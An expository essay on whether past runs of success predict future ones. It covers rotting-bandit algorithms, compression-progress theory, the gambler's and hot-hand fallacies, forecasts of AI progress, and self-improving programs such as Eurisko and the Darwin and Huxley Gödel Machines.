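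If the improver can measure gains exactly, following the latest gain is close to the best possible rule. Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2018), in *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones*, report a result that Hoda Heidari and colleagues proved in 2016. Suppose there are $K$ options, and no option starts above $L$ or drops by more than $L$ in a single use. Compared with somebody who knows every payoff in advance, the rule loses at most

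$$L(K-1)$$

in total, no matter how many rounds there are. With tricks A and B, that is at most 8, and the actual loss was 1. The loss stays small because the rule has to use a declining option only once too often to find out that it has declined. No rule can do much better, since for every rule there is some problem on which it loses at least half as much.

When measurements are noisy, a trick's latest gain may partly reflect chance. Averaging over many uses gives a more precise estimate, but includes outdated gains. Levine and colleagues averaged over a recent window of fixed length and showed that the total loss over $T$ rounds grows at most in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

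Seznec and colleagues improved on this with an algorithm called FEWA, which compares the options by their latest gain, then by the average of their last two gains, then their last three, and so on. It drops an option as soon as any of these windows shows it further behind the leader than noise could plausibly explain. Short windows reveal a sudden collapse, while long ones reveal a small but lasting disadvantage. The total loss then grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, again apart from logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this reduces the loss from 10,000 to 1,000. The loss grows at the same rate in bandit problems where nothing declines, so depletion adds little to the loss if the algorithm allows for it.

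Knowing how tricks of a given kind usually decline helps even more. In another version of the problem, Levine and colleagues assume that each option follows one of a known set of curves. An option's $n$th use might pay $n^{-0.1}$ or $n^{-0.4}$ on average. Their algorithm adds up an option's payoffs and picks the curve whose predicted total is closest. If the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1, ten uses are not enough to tell these two curves apart, because the predicted totals are 8.6 and 5.7 and the typical error in the total is 3.2. A hundred uses are usually enough, because the predicted totals are then about 70 and 25 and the typical error is 10.

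With such curves, the algorithm's expected total loss shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds increases. Identifying the curves adds almost no loss in the long run, because every option keeps declining and even a perfectly informed chooser would eventually use each one many times. If each option's payoff also includes an unknown constant part, the loss grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The hard part in practice is getting the list of curves, which has to come from experience with earlier tricks of the same kind.

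### Decay through use and decay through time

Some tricks become less effective with use because they deplete a stock of improvements, while others become less effective over time as rivals copy them, whether or not the improver uses them. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) presents a rule, RAW-UCB, that does nearly as well as possible in either situation without requiring information about which one applies.

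For each option, the rule averages the latest gain alone, then the latest two, the latest three and so on. It adds a margin for measurement error to each average, with smaller margins for averages that cover more gains. If gains can only fall, each sum is very probably at least as large as the next gain, so the lowest sum gives the tightest upper limit. The rule then uses the option whose lowest sum is highest.

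No rule can guarantee good results when both kinds of decay are present. Suppose an improver has 1,000 rounds and two tricks. Trick C yields 0.5 per use for the first 500 rounds, then nothing once rivals have copied it. Trick D yields 1 for each of its first 500 uses, then either keeps yielding 1 or yields nothing. If D never runs out, the improver should use it in every round, for a total of 1,000. If D does run out, the improver should use C for the first 500 rounds and D for the rest, for a total of 750. In that case, always choosing the trick that currently yields more would gain only 500.

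By the time the improver has used D often enough to see whether it runs out, C has stopped working. The best compromise is to use C in 250 of the first 500 rounds, which gives a total reward 125 lower than the ideal plan in either case. Seznec and colleagues prove that such a shortfall can't be avoided in general. With rewards between 0 and 1 per round, any rule can fall short of the ideal total by an eighth of the number of rounds, so its average loss per round does not shrink with experience.

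All these guarantees also assume that rewards never rise, an assumption that unlocking violates. When rewards can rise, past gains don't limit the next one. A trick that yields nothing for its first hundred uses and 10 per use after that looks just like a worthless trick throughout the first hundred. Seznec and colleagues note that rising rewards make the problem much harder even without noise. The success of rules that follow recent gains is therefore not a reason to abandon a method that might need sustained effort before it produces any.

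An improver may also be able to replace declining tricks with new ones. Kim, Vojnović and Yun (2022), in *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits*, study an unlimited supply of options whose payoffs each fall by at most $\rho$ per use. Their algorithm keeps an option until its estimated payoff falls below a threshold, then discards it and tries a new one. In long searches, the loss per round is roughly proportional to the cube root of $\rho$, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. Halving that loss would require tricks that decline eight times more slowly. Depletion therefore still reduces payoffs when the supply of new tricks is unlimited, because the improver has to keep searching for good ones.

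### How recently the last breakthrough came

Bandit rules work best when every use of a trick produces a measurable gain. But many research problems produce nothing for long periods and then a breakthrough. A system that chooses its own problems has to judge which ones can still yield progress, and a self-improving program faces a similar choice when it decides which of its versions to develop further. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) ask whether past breakthroughs on a problem help predict further ones.

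They measure progress by compression. Any data can be written as a string of zeros and ones, and any program that prints the string is a description of it. The string's *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest such program. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very short description, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself.

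Short programs can take a long time to run. A short program can calculate the first million binary digits of π, but a longer program that stores the digits prints them faster. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore consider the shortest program that prints a string within a limited number of steps. As the limit rises, the length of that program stays the same until the extra time allows a shorter one, and then it drops. The graph of length against time is the string's *complexity profile*, and each drop is *compression progress*.

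To apply this to a learning system, they join new data to a compressed record of everything the system already knows and treat the result as one string. The new data may be noise, which allows no progress, or it may contain regularities of its own. It may also reveal a shorter description of what the system already knew. They consider this last case the most interesting, and it resembles unlocking.

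Their main result concerns the *stagnation length*, the gap between the last drop and the point the search has reached. They measure it in bits of complexity, using a second kind of profile that divides a description into a model that captures the string's regularities and a list of the random details the model leaves open. Suppose the last drop came with a model of $m$ bits and reduced the whole description to $k$ bits. If the search has since covered all models of fewer than $t$ bits without another drop, the stagnation length is $t-m$.

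The result comes from counting strings. If there are no more drops, the string has $k-m$ bits of random detail. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so about $2^{k-m}$ strings fit this case. If another drop is still to come, the final model has at least $t$ bits and the whole description has fewer than $k$, which leaves fewer than $k-t$ random bits. Adding up all the possible later drops gives roughly $2^{k-t}$ strings. If all strings of the same length are equally likely, then

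$$P(\text{another drop}) \approx \frac{2^{k-t}}{2^{k-m}} = 2^{-(t-m)}$$

Each extra bit of stagnation halves the chance of further progress. About half of the remaining chance lies in the next bit and seven-eighths in the next three.

### Three assumptions about the world

The calculation depends on a prior, which assigns a probability to each string the system might encounter. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three priors. The *length prior* depends only on a string's length, as if somebody had typed the string at random. Solomonoff's *algorithmic prior* is the probability that a randomly typed program would print the string, so it favours strings with short descriptions. Schmidhuber's *speed prior* also favours programs that finish quickly.

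The table applies their formulas to a string whose last drop came at $m = 20$ and left a description of $k = 100$ bits. The search has reached $t = 35$, so the stagnation length is 15. The figures omit the theorem's logarithmic terms.

| Prior | Chance of another drop | Expected saving if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 in 16,000 | 2 bits |
| Algorithmic | 1 in 260 | 32.5 bits |
| Speed | almost zero | 33 bits |

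The chance of another drop is about 64 times as high under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior, and the saving is about 16 times as large, so the expected progress is about 1,000 times as great. This advantage grows with the square of $k-t$, the room left for improvement. The algorithmic prior predicts more progress because it gives more weight to strings with short descriptions, and a string with a large drop ahead has a short description.

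The speed prior assigns very little probability to further progress, because it gives hardly any weight to strings whose short descriptions take extremely long to run. If a better description existed and ran fast enough to get significant weight, the search would already have found it.

Under the length and algorithmic priors, a recent success makes success on the next attempt more likely. The number and size of earlier successes hardly matter, provided they are not tiny. A problem that yielded ten breakthroughs and then stagnated for 15 bits is about as promising as one whose only breakthrough came at the same point as the last of those ten. By contrast, machine learning algorithms that choose their own tasks often favour those with the largest recent gains.

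### Experiments with small programs

The theorem concerns running times that no real computer could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also tested the idea on three simple systems, each of which can in principle perform any computation. They ran every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps:

| System | How it works | Programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-tag systems | Read the first symbol of a word, add the symbols that a rule prescribes to the end, and delete the first two | About 120 million |
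| Rule 110 | Update a row of 512 cells, each according to its own state and its two neighbours' | About 34 million |
| Brainfuck | Run a programming language with eight one-character instructions, leaving out the one for input | About 2.3 billion |

When several programs with different running times produced the same output, that output's profile showed how much progress followed each period of stagnation. With the outputs weighted by each prior, the average remaining progress shrank in all three systems as the time since the last drop grew. The algorithmic prior predicted more remaining progress than the length prior. The speed prior predicted more than it does in the theorem, especially for Rule 110, where no programs finish very quickly.

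These experiments show that the pattern doesn't depend on impossibly long running times. They are weaker evidence about research problems, because a scientific field might have regularities at many more levels. The longest Rule 110 programs had 25 bits and the longest Brainfuck programs had 11 instructions, so every output had a very short description.

### What the theorem can't tell an improver

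The theorem's logarithmic terms are a serious limitation because they make the exponent uncertain by some multiple of the logarithm of the string's length. For a string of a million bits, that logarithm is about 20, so even if the multiple is only 1, the true chance of another drop could be a million times higher or lower than $2^{-(t-m)}$. A stagnation of 15 bits is then almost no evidence against another drop, though a stagnation of several hundred bits would still be strong evidence.

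Converting bits of stagnation into time is harder still, because it relies on the *busy beaver function*, the longest time a program of a given length can run before it halts. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. For the simplest Turing machines, idealized computers with a fixed number of internal states, the longest run that eventually halts is 107 steps with four states and 47,176,870 with five. One more bit of stagnation can therefore stand for an enormous additional search. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept this because it makes the theorem independent of any particular computer, but an improver can't use the theorem to tell how many days without progress should count as a long time.

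In some searches, how recent the last success was also doesn't help predict the next one. In Jones's model of recipes, the next attempt is no more likely to set a record if the latest attempt set one than if the last record was set long ago. Time since the last success is informative only if a recent success is evidence about the structure that remains to be found.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that real domains have as short a memory as their priors imply. Living things and the weather have regularities at many levels, and each discovery tends to raise new puzzles. In such a domain, a long, steady series of discoveries should be better evidence of more to come than one recent success, because such a series seldom ends abruptly. Nobody has yet worked out which priors would favour such domains.

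They also suggest that an experienced system could use different priors for different kinds of data. It might expect progress to level off early on a noisy recording and continue for longer on a mathematical proof. To learn which expectation suits which kind, it would need a record of how earlier problems of each kind turned out.

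## How people misjudge runs of success

People, like the learning systems Herrmann and Schmidhuber imagine, predict different patterns for different kinds of sequence, but they often predict the wrong one. Someone who commits the *gambler's fallacy* treats an independent sequence as anti-inductive, believing that a run of one outcome makes the opposite outcome more likely even though earlier outcomes have no effect on later ones. The *hot-hand belief*, named after basketball players who seem unable to miss, is that a run of successes will continue. People who hold it treat the sequence as inductive, which is sometimes correct.

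### Expecting a reversal

People who try to make up a random sequence include too few streaks. Rabin (2000) calculates the size of this error in *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (a working paper, published in a journal in 2002), using experiments by Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu. People repeated an outcome 46% of the time after it had come up once, 38% after twice in a row and 30% after three or more.

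In a 1987 experiment that Rabin describes, Gold and Hester told students that a coin painted red and black had landed red on its last four flips. Each student could then take 70 points for certain or gamble on winning 100 with the next flip. Of the 29 students who needed red to win, 24 took the certain points, compared with 8 of the 30 who needed black. When another group spent 24 minutes on word puzzles before choosing, the difference shrank: 18 of the 32 who needed red took the certain points, compared with 13 of the 29 who needed black. Apparently these students thought a rest made the coin more likely to continue its streak.

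The gambler's fallacy costs money in lotteries where the winners share the pot, because an unpopular number pays more. In New Jersey's daily lottery, numbers that won again within two weeks paid $349 on average, while numbers that had not won for at least eight weeks paid $260. Players had been avoiding recently drawn numbers, which were the better bets. New Jersey had only 16 of these quick repeats, but Maryland's lottery shows the same avoidance more directly. Three days after a number won there, the typical count of bets on it was down 36%.

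### Reversal from chance, continuation from skill

The same person can expect a run of one outcome to end and a run of their own successes to continue. In an experiment published in 2004, 32 students in London predicted whether a computerized roulette wheel would stop on red or blue, and rated their confidence before each of 200 spins. The longer a colour's run, the less likely they were to predict it again. But the longer their own run of correct predictions, the more confident they became in the next one, at least for runs of up to four. Neither kind of run affected the next spin, which always had even odds.

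A follow-up experiment showed 33 students in Israel strings of two symbols and asked what had produced them. The students tended to attribute streaky strings to human skill, such as a basketball player's shots, and strings that switched often to chance, such as coin tosses. The psychologists who ran both experiments suggest that people learn these expectations from experience. Human performance often comes in streaks, while many natural processes resemble drawing from a stock without replacing what has been taken.

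Sundali and Croson (2006) observed people playing roulette in a casino and found both beliefs too. Players who expected the wheel to reverse also tended to expect their own luck to last.

The essay *What if human reasoning is anti-inductive?* proposes that people mostly reason by trusting a pattern less the more often they see it. The roulette experiment is evidence against a claim this general, because the students doubted runs of a colour but trusted their own runs of success.

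Five successful changes to a program are both a human performance and five draws from a stock of possible improvements. People may therefore expect the run to continue if they think about the programmer, and expect it to end if they think about the program.

### One error that produces both beliefs

Rabin's model derives both beliefs from a single mistake. Suppose an observer knows that a financial analyst succeeds in half of all years, and that the results are in fact independent. The observer nevertheless treats them as draws without replacement from a small urn. If the urn holds $N$ balls and a share $\theta$ of them are good, the observer's forecast after one success is

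$$\frac{\theta N-1}{N-1}$$

In Rabin's model, people judge independent outcomes as if they were balls drawn from an urn without replacement. If the urn starts with 5 good balls in 10 and the first draw is good, they put the chance of a second good draw at 4/9 instead of 1/2. With 2 good balls in 4, they put it at 1/3. The smaller the urn, the stronger the gambler's fallacy. For simplicity, Rabin assumes that the urn refills after every two draws, which he concedes is artificial.

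If the observer doesn't know how good the analyst is, the same mistake makes a streak look like exceptional skill. An average analyst has a 1/4 chance of succeeding two years running, but an observer with an urn of four puts the chance at 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6. So after two successes, the observer is too quick to conclude that the analyst is better than average.

In one of Rabin's examples, five analysts in seven succeed half the time, one always succeeds and one never does. The table compares the correct forecast of another success with the forecast of an observer whose urn holds four balls:

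| Successes so far | Correct forecast | Observer's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 56% |
| 2 | 72% | 80% |
| 3 | 81% | 84% |

After one success, the expected reversal dominates and the forecast is too low. After two it is too high, partly because the urn has just refilled. After three the observer again expects a reversal, but has become so convinced of the analyst's skill that the forecast is still too high. (The observer also starts out thinking that 17% of analysts always succeed, when the true figure is 14%, because of similar mistakes about earlier analysts.)

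Someone who expects successes and failures to even out over a few attempts will see differences in talent where there are none. Suppose a manager watches many programmers make two attempts each, and they all succeed half the time. Half of them will have one success and one failure. But a manager who treats each programmer's results as draws without replacement from an urn of two successes and two failures expects two-thirds of average programmers to have such a mixed record. If the manager thinks that success rates of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 are all possible, the manager will conclude from the shortage of mixed records that nobody is average.

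The mistake has a different effect when people choose what to keep watching. Rabin considers an investor who drops any analyst after two bad years and keeps the others for four. All the analysts are average, but the investor ends up believing that 11% never succeed and only 4% always do. The investor watches analysts who start well for long enough to correct the first impression, but drops those who start badly too soon to correct it. In the same way, an improver who abandons each family of tricks after two failures could become too pessimistic about untried families.

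*The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies* (Rabin and Vayanos, 2009) extends the model to cases where the underlying quality can change, as when a fund replaces its managers. If returns are in fact independent, an investor who is sure that managers stay for a while expects short streaks to reverse and long ones to continue.

More evidence doesn't always correct the observer in Rabin's model, who treats outcomes as balls drawn from an urn without replacement. An urn with three good balls and one bad one can't produce two failures in a row, so when an analyst who succeeds three-quarters of the time eventually fails twice in a row, the observer concludes that the analyst is only average. Noor and Payró (2026) avoid this result by supposing that people think a coin's bias corrects itself after a streak, so they never rule out the true bias. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence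 of Binary Events*, favour an explanation based on Rabin's model.

### The basketball players who did have hot hands

For thirty years, basketball was the standard example of people seeing streaks that weren't there. In 1985 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky had 26 players from Cornell University's teams take about 100 shots each, from a distance where they would make roughly half. The players hit 49% of shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. The difference was not statistically significant, and the psychologists concluded that the hot hand was an illusion.

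Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a flaw in the comparison. To see it, toss a fair coin three times and write down every result that immediately follows a head. Two of the eight possible sequences, TTT and TTH, give nothing to write down. The other six are equally likely:

| Sequence | Results written down | Share that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| THT | T | 0 |
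| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The average of the last column is 5/12, although earlier flips don't affect later ones. Four of the eight recorded results are heads, as expected. But the average gives HHH and HHT, which supply two results each, the same weight as sequences that supply one, so the heads that cluster in HHH count too little.

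A player with a 50% chance of making each of 100 shots will therefore seem, on average, to shoot 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figures for this bias, and the average advantage after hits rose from 3 points to 13. That is about the gap between a median three-point shooter in the NBA and the best one. Of the 25 players with enough data, 19 shot better after hits. In a later study of Olympic players who took 40 shots each, the same correction changed the difference from −2 points to +18.

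The size of the effect is less certain than these averages suggest. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2019) argues that measuring it well would take far more shots, and finds evidence of streaks for only one player in the Cornell data. The blog post *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015) accepts the correction but defends two other findings from 1985, that fans greatly overestimate the effect and that people see hot hands even in random sequences.

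An improver who studies past projects can make the mistake that misled the psychologists. Suppose each project has four tricks, and each trick independently has a 1/2 chance of working. If the improver calculates how often a success followed a success in each project, then averages across projects, the result will be about 40%, and a success will seem to make the next one less likely. Pooling all the tricks removes this bias but can create the opposite one, because successes cluster in the easier projects. Miller and Sanjurjo also used a safer test, which compares each player's record with random reorderings of the same hits and misses. An improver can do the same with each project's record.

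### Judges who expect their cases to alternate

The gambler's fallacy also appears to affect professionals who judge one case after another. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, examined three groups:

| Group | Data | Effect of the previous decision |
|---|---|---|
| US asylum judges | 150,357 cases | Up to 3.3 points less likely to grant asylum after granting it |
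| Loan officers in India | An experiment with 188 officers | 8 points less likely to approve a loan after approving one, if paid for every approval |
| Baseball umpires | 1.5 million pitches | 1.5 points less likely to call a strike after calling one |

The sample sizes for the judges and umpires come from Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #46*, and the loan officers' figures from Chicago Booth Review's *What's Next, Heads or Tails?*

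Differences in the quality of the cases don't explain these patterns. The courts assigned asylum cases to judges at random, and the judges heard them in order of filing. The experimenters shuffled the loan files. Cameras recorded where each pitch crossed the plate, so Chen and colleagues could compare calls on pitches in the same place. The umpires' bias more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone, where the right call was least obvious. In all three groups, the bias was stronger after two identical decisions in a row.

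Chen and colleagues can't entirely exclude a contrast effect, in which a middling case looks worse because the one before it was excellent. But in the asylum and loan data, the bias depended on whether the previous case had been approved, not on how good it was. The bias was significantly weaker when loan officers' pay depended more on the quality of the loans they approved.

A reviewer who relies on judgement to decide whether each new trick works could create an anti-inductive record, in which a success makes the next success less likely, even if the tricks are independent. After approving one trick, the reviewer feels that a failure is due and sets a slightly higher standard for the next. Anyone who later studied the record might wrongly attribute this pattern to the tricks. A fixed measurement, with the margin for success set in advance, prevents this.

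### Streaks in the wild

The psychologists Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett proposed in 2009 that people evolved to expect streaks by default. Fruit, nests and herds come in clumps, so for most of human history finding one item was a good sign that more were nearby. Wilke and Barrett asked American students and Shuar people, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, to predict hits and misses in computer tasks about things such as fruit and coin tosses. The sequences were random, but both groups expected streaks in every task. Only the American students predicting coin tosses expected them less strongly, which Wilke and Barrett attribute to the students' experience with truly random devices.

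The results fit an evolved default, but they would also fit a habit that people in both societies learn from looking for things. Either way, the argument is about finding a patch, and a forager also has to decide when to leave it. Suppose a bush has 20 places where a berry might grow, and is equally likely to hold 4 berries or 16. A forager who checks the places in random order and finds a berry every time should become more optimistic over the first three finds, as the chance of finding another at the next place rises from 50% to 76%. By then the bush almost certainly started with 16 berries, so each further find just reduces the number left. After twelve finds the chance is back to 50%, and after fifteen it is 20%.

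The longest runs of success thus occur in patches that are nearly empty. If the bushes all held about the same number of berries, even the first find would slightly lower the chance of another, as with the finite pool of tricks. Expecting streaks therefore helps an improver when a new method has just produced its first results and nobody knows how much it can do. It becomes misleading once the improver knows roughly how much the method can yield and further success mainly uses it up.

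### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasting a technology also requires people to judge how long a run of improvements will last. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, answered questions about AI and other subjects. The institute's review of the results in 2025 gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts on AI had assigned to the progress that actually occurred:

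| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI every time, the superforecasters by more. How strongly this counts against them depends on how closely the four results are connected. If the results were independent and the forecasts were sound, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000. But the same advances in language models raised all these scores. If a gold medal guaranteed the other three results, the chance would have been 2.3%, or 1 in 43. The four misses are therefore good evidence that these forecasters underestimated language models, but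 little more than one observation about how people forecast technology.

On other questions, the tournament's participants were too optimistic about how cheap green hydrogen would become and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, so their forecasts do not suggest a general tendency to underestimate progress. AI researchers have also overestimated progress in their own field. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

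The misses also don't show why the forecasts were low. One forecaster might have thought that a slowdown was due after several good years, which would be the gambler's fallacy. Another might have had a sound argument about depletion that proved wrong, and a third might have known little about language models. To show a bias about runs of success, researchers would need forecasts from many unrelated fields, and would have to check whether people underestimated progress more often after a long run than after a short one.

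A changed forecast is weaker evidence of bias than a wrong one, because the change may be a reasonable response to news. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Unlike a list of past successes, that estimate bears directly on whether gains in ability feed back into research.

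As with Samuelson's prices, forecasters who expect to shorten their timelines next year should shorten them now. A long series of revisions in the same direction would therefore suggest the group reacts too slowly to evidence. But the group has revised in both directions, and in December 2025 it lengthened its timelines by several years.

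## What self-improving programs have shown

The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on whether gains in AI ability feed back into research. Since about 1980, researchers have tested this on a small scale by building programs that rewrite parts of themselves and seeing how much they improve.

### Eurisko

Eurisko, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, searched for good designs by following *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. Lenat's earlier program, the Automated Mathematician (AM), had used heuristics to invent and judge mathematical concepts. Eurisko stored its heuristics as data in the programming language Lisp, so one heuristic could rewrite another or itself. For example, it began with "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". Lenat said the hardest part was finding a notation in which heuristics could usually change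 themselves without breaking.

Lenat applied Eurisko to circuit design and to Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. The program became Traveller champion without ever having played a human. But its new heuristics led to too few further ones, and it stalled even though Lenat had been weeding out bad heuristics by hand.

In the mailing-list post *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Yudkowsky quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says Lenat concluded that researchers had already found most of the big wins, so progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. Lenat went on to do that in a project called Cyc. Yudkowsky replies that Lenat was wrong, pointing out that Cyc had failed all its major goals. He later argued that Eurisko stalled because it changed its heuristics blindly or by simple rules, without the abstract understanding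 that lets people skip most of a search.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber raised a different problem in 1987. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), he argued that Eurisko's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed useless heuristics. If so, Lenat deserves part of the credit for the program's results.

Lenat blamed depletion and Yudkowsky blamed a weak improver. A single run of one program fits both explanations. To separate them, someone would have to give Eurisko's final heuristics to a better improver and see whether it found more. The Traveller championship doesn't separate them, because it measured the quality of a fleet, not the program's ability to find another useful heuristic. The failure of Cyc doesn't either, because big wins could be scarce even if Cyc was a poor way to collect small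 ones.

### The bootstrap fallacy

Eurisko and similar programs led many AI researchers to dismiss the idea of a program that improves itself without limit. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that they called it the "bootstrap fallacy", because half a century of attempts had all stalled at a disappointingly low level. Hall agrees that many specific programs failed in this way, but asks whether every possible program would.

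One argument that the past success of self-improvement tricks counts against their future success comes from animals. Chimpanzees learn a good deal, but they will never build a chimp-level AI. Another argument, from learning theory, is that a fast learner has to make strong assumptions about what it is learning, and those assumptions limit what it can learn.

On the other side, Hall points out that evolution faces the same search problem as AM and should have stalled at single-celled life, but it didn't. He is most persuaded by the argument that science has no apparent upper limit, even though each scientist does, so a machine with human-level intelligence could improve without limit by imitating a whole scientific community. This argument is weaker than it looks, because science has also grown by recruiting more scientists, and its history doesn't show how long a community of fixed size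 could keep up the pace.

Hall also suggests that unlimited self-improvement may require a level of ability slightly above the average person's. This possibility undermines the case for the bootstrap fallacy. If twenty programs have failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/22 chance of success. But if all twenty were far below the level Hall suggests, they would have failed whether or not reaching it makes unlimited self-improvement possible, so their failures are no evidence about programs above it. The failures do count against the idea that a simple program could improve itself without limit.

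### Flatline or explode

Yudkowsky's post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) makes nearly the opposite prediction. It argues that if a process that is good at improving other processes is turned on itself, its progress should either flatline or explode, and is extremely unlikely to continue at anything like a human pace.

A self-improving program can be compared to a nuclear pile, with each gain $k$ times the one before. After 100 rounds, the latest gain will be within a factor of ten of the first only if $k$ is between 0.977 and 1.023. If $k$ could be anything from 0 to 2, steady progress would be a coincidence.

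The prediction is much less secure if $k$ can change. In his 1998 post, Yudkowsky described self-improvement with the equation $y' = P(y)$, in which the rate of progress depends on the ability $y$ already reached. (He added that he would bet all his worldly possessions against a real AI following it.) Suppose progress is proportional to the square root of ability, so that ability has diminishing returns:

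$$y' = \sqrt{y}, \qquad y(0)=1, \qquad y(t) = \left(1+\frac{t}{2}\right)^2$$

Ability reaches 36 at time 10 and 121 at time 20. It keeps growing without exploding, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If returns diminish in this way, a closed loop can produce moderate growth without fine tuning.

Short experiments can't test the prediction well. After seven rounds, the latest gain is within a factor of ten of the first for any $k$ between 0.72 and 1.39, so a system that will eventually level off and one that will eventually explode can both look steady for that long.

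### An archive of self-rewriting agents

In 2003 Schmidhuber described the *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never feasible. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

Their system improves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model, which never changes, and the code around it, which controls its tools and how it works through a problem. The first agent could only run commands and edit files. In every round, the system does the following:

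1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High-scoring agents have a better chance, as do those with few children, but no agent's chance is ever zero.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The system tests the resulting child on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of problems from SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Picking the luckiest agent can't explain the SWE-bench gain, because if all 80 new agents had been no better than the first, the highest score among them would have been about 33% on a test of 60 problems.

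The gains also carried over to problems that were not used to select agents. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the first agent's 20%.

Two of the best agent's ancestors, created at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but each had descendants that beat every earlier agent. A program that kept only improvements would have discarded both. In a comparison run without an archive, the system always modified its latest working version, and one bad change made later improvements harder.

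In another comparison run, the first agent wrote every modification, so the improver never got better, and the run's gains tapered off quickly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-improvement is essential for sustained progress. The result supports this, but the improvers in the two runs also had different agents to modify, so the difference in gains doesn't measure how much better the later improvers were.

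The system gives high scorers more chances to reproduce because Zhang and colleagues assume that agents that code better are also better at improving their own code. *Hyperagents* (2026) calls this assumption a limitation and describes a version in which agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes.

### Do good agents have good descendants?

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption directly. They took the family trees from completed runs and compared each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants. They did this for the Darwin machine and for SICA, another system that favours high scorers. They also tested a predictor based on an agent's *clade*, meaning the agent and all its descendants. A correlation of 1 would be perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no linear relationship:

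| Predictor of the best descendant's score | SWE-bench (60 problems) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Agent's own score, Darwin machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Clade's success rate, Huxley machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

An agent's success was therefore weak evidence of later success. Agents' own scores accounted for only 8% to 20% of the variation in how well their best descendants did (the squares of the correlations).

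Even these figures may overstate how well a good score predicts further improvement. A child inherits nearly all of its parent's code, so its score would resemble the parent's even if no agent ever improved. The Darwin machine also gives high scorers more children, and the best of many descendants tends to score higher than the best of a few. But noise in the agents' scores weakens the correlations.

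The answer is different if the question is how much the descendants will gain. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between an agent's score and its best descendant's score, and suppose that both kinds of score vary equally widely. The correlation between the agent's score and the gain over that score is then

$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

With $\rho = 0.4$, this is about −0.55. A high-scoring agent would then tend to have higher-scoring descendants, but they would improve on its score by less. Wang and colleagues don't report how widely the scores varied, but the sign would change only if the best descendants' scores varied at least two to four times as much as the agents' own. Some of this negative relationship is regression to the mean, since a lucky high score is hard to improve on.

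The Huxley machine therefore chooses parents by the record of the whole clade, adding up the tests that an agent and its descendants have passed and failed:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade}}{\text{tests passed} + \text{tests failed in the clade}}$$

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 30 tests and its children pass 10 of 40, while agent B passes 9 of 30 and its children pass 24 of 40. A has the higher score, but pooling each agent's results with its children's gives 31% for A's clade and 47% for B's, so the system is more likely to pick B. It draws a random plausible success rate for each clade and picks the clade with the highest. Clades with few tests have a wide range of plausible rates, so they are still picked sometimes.

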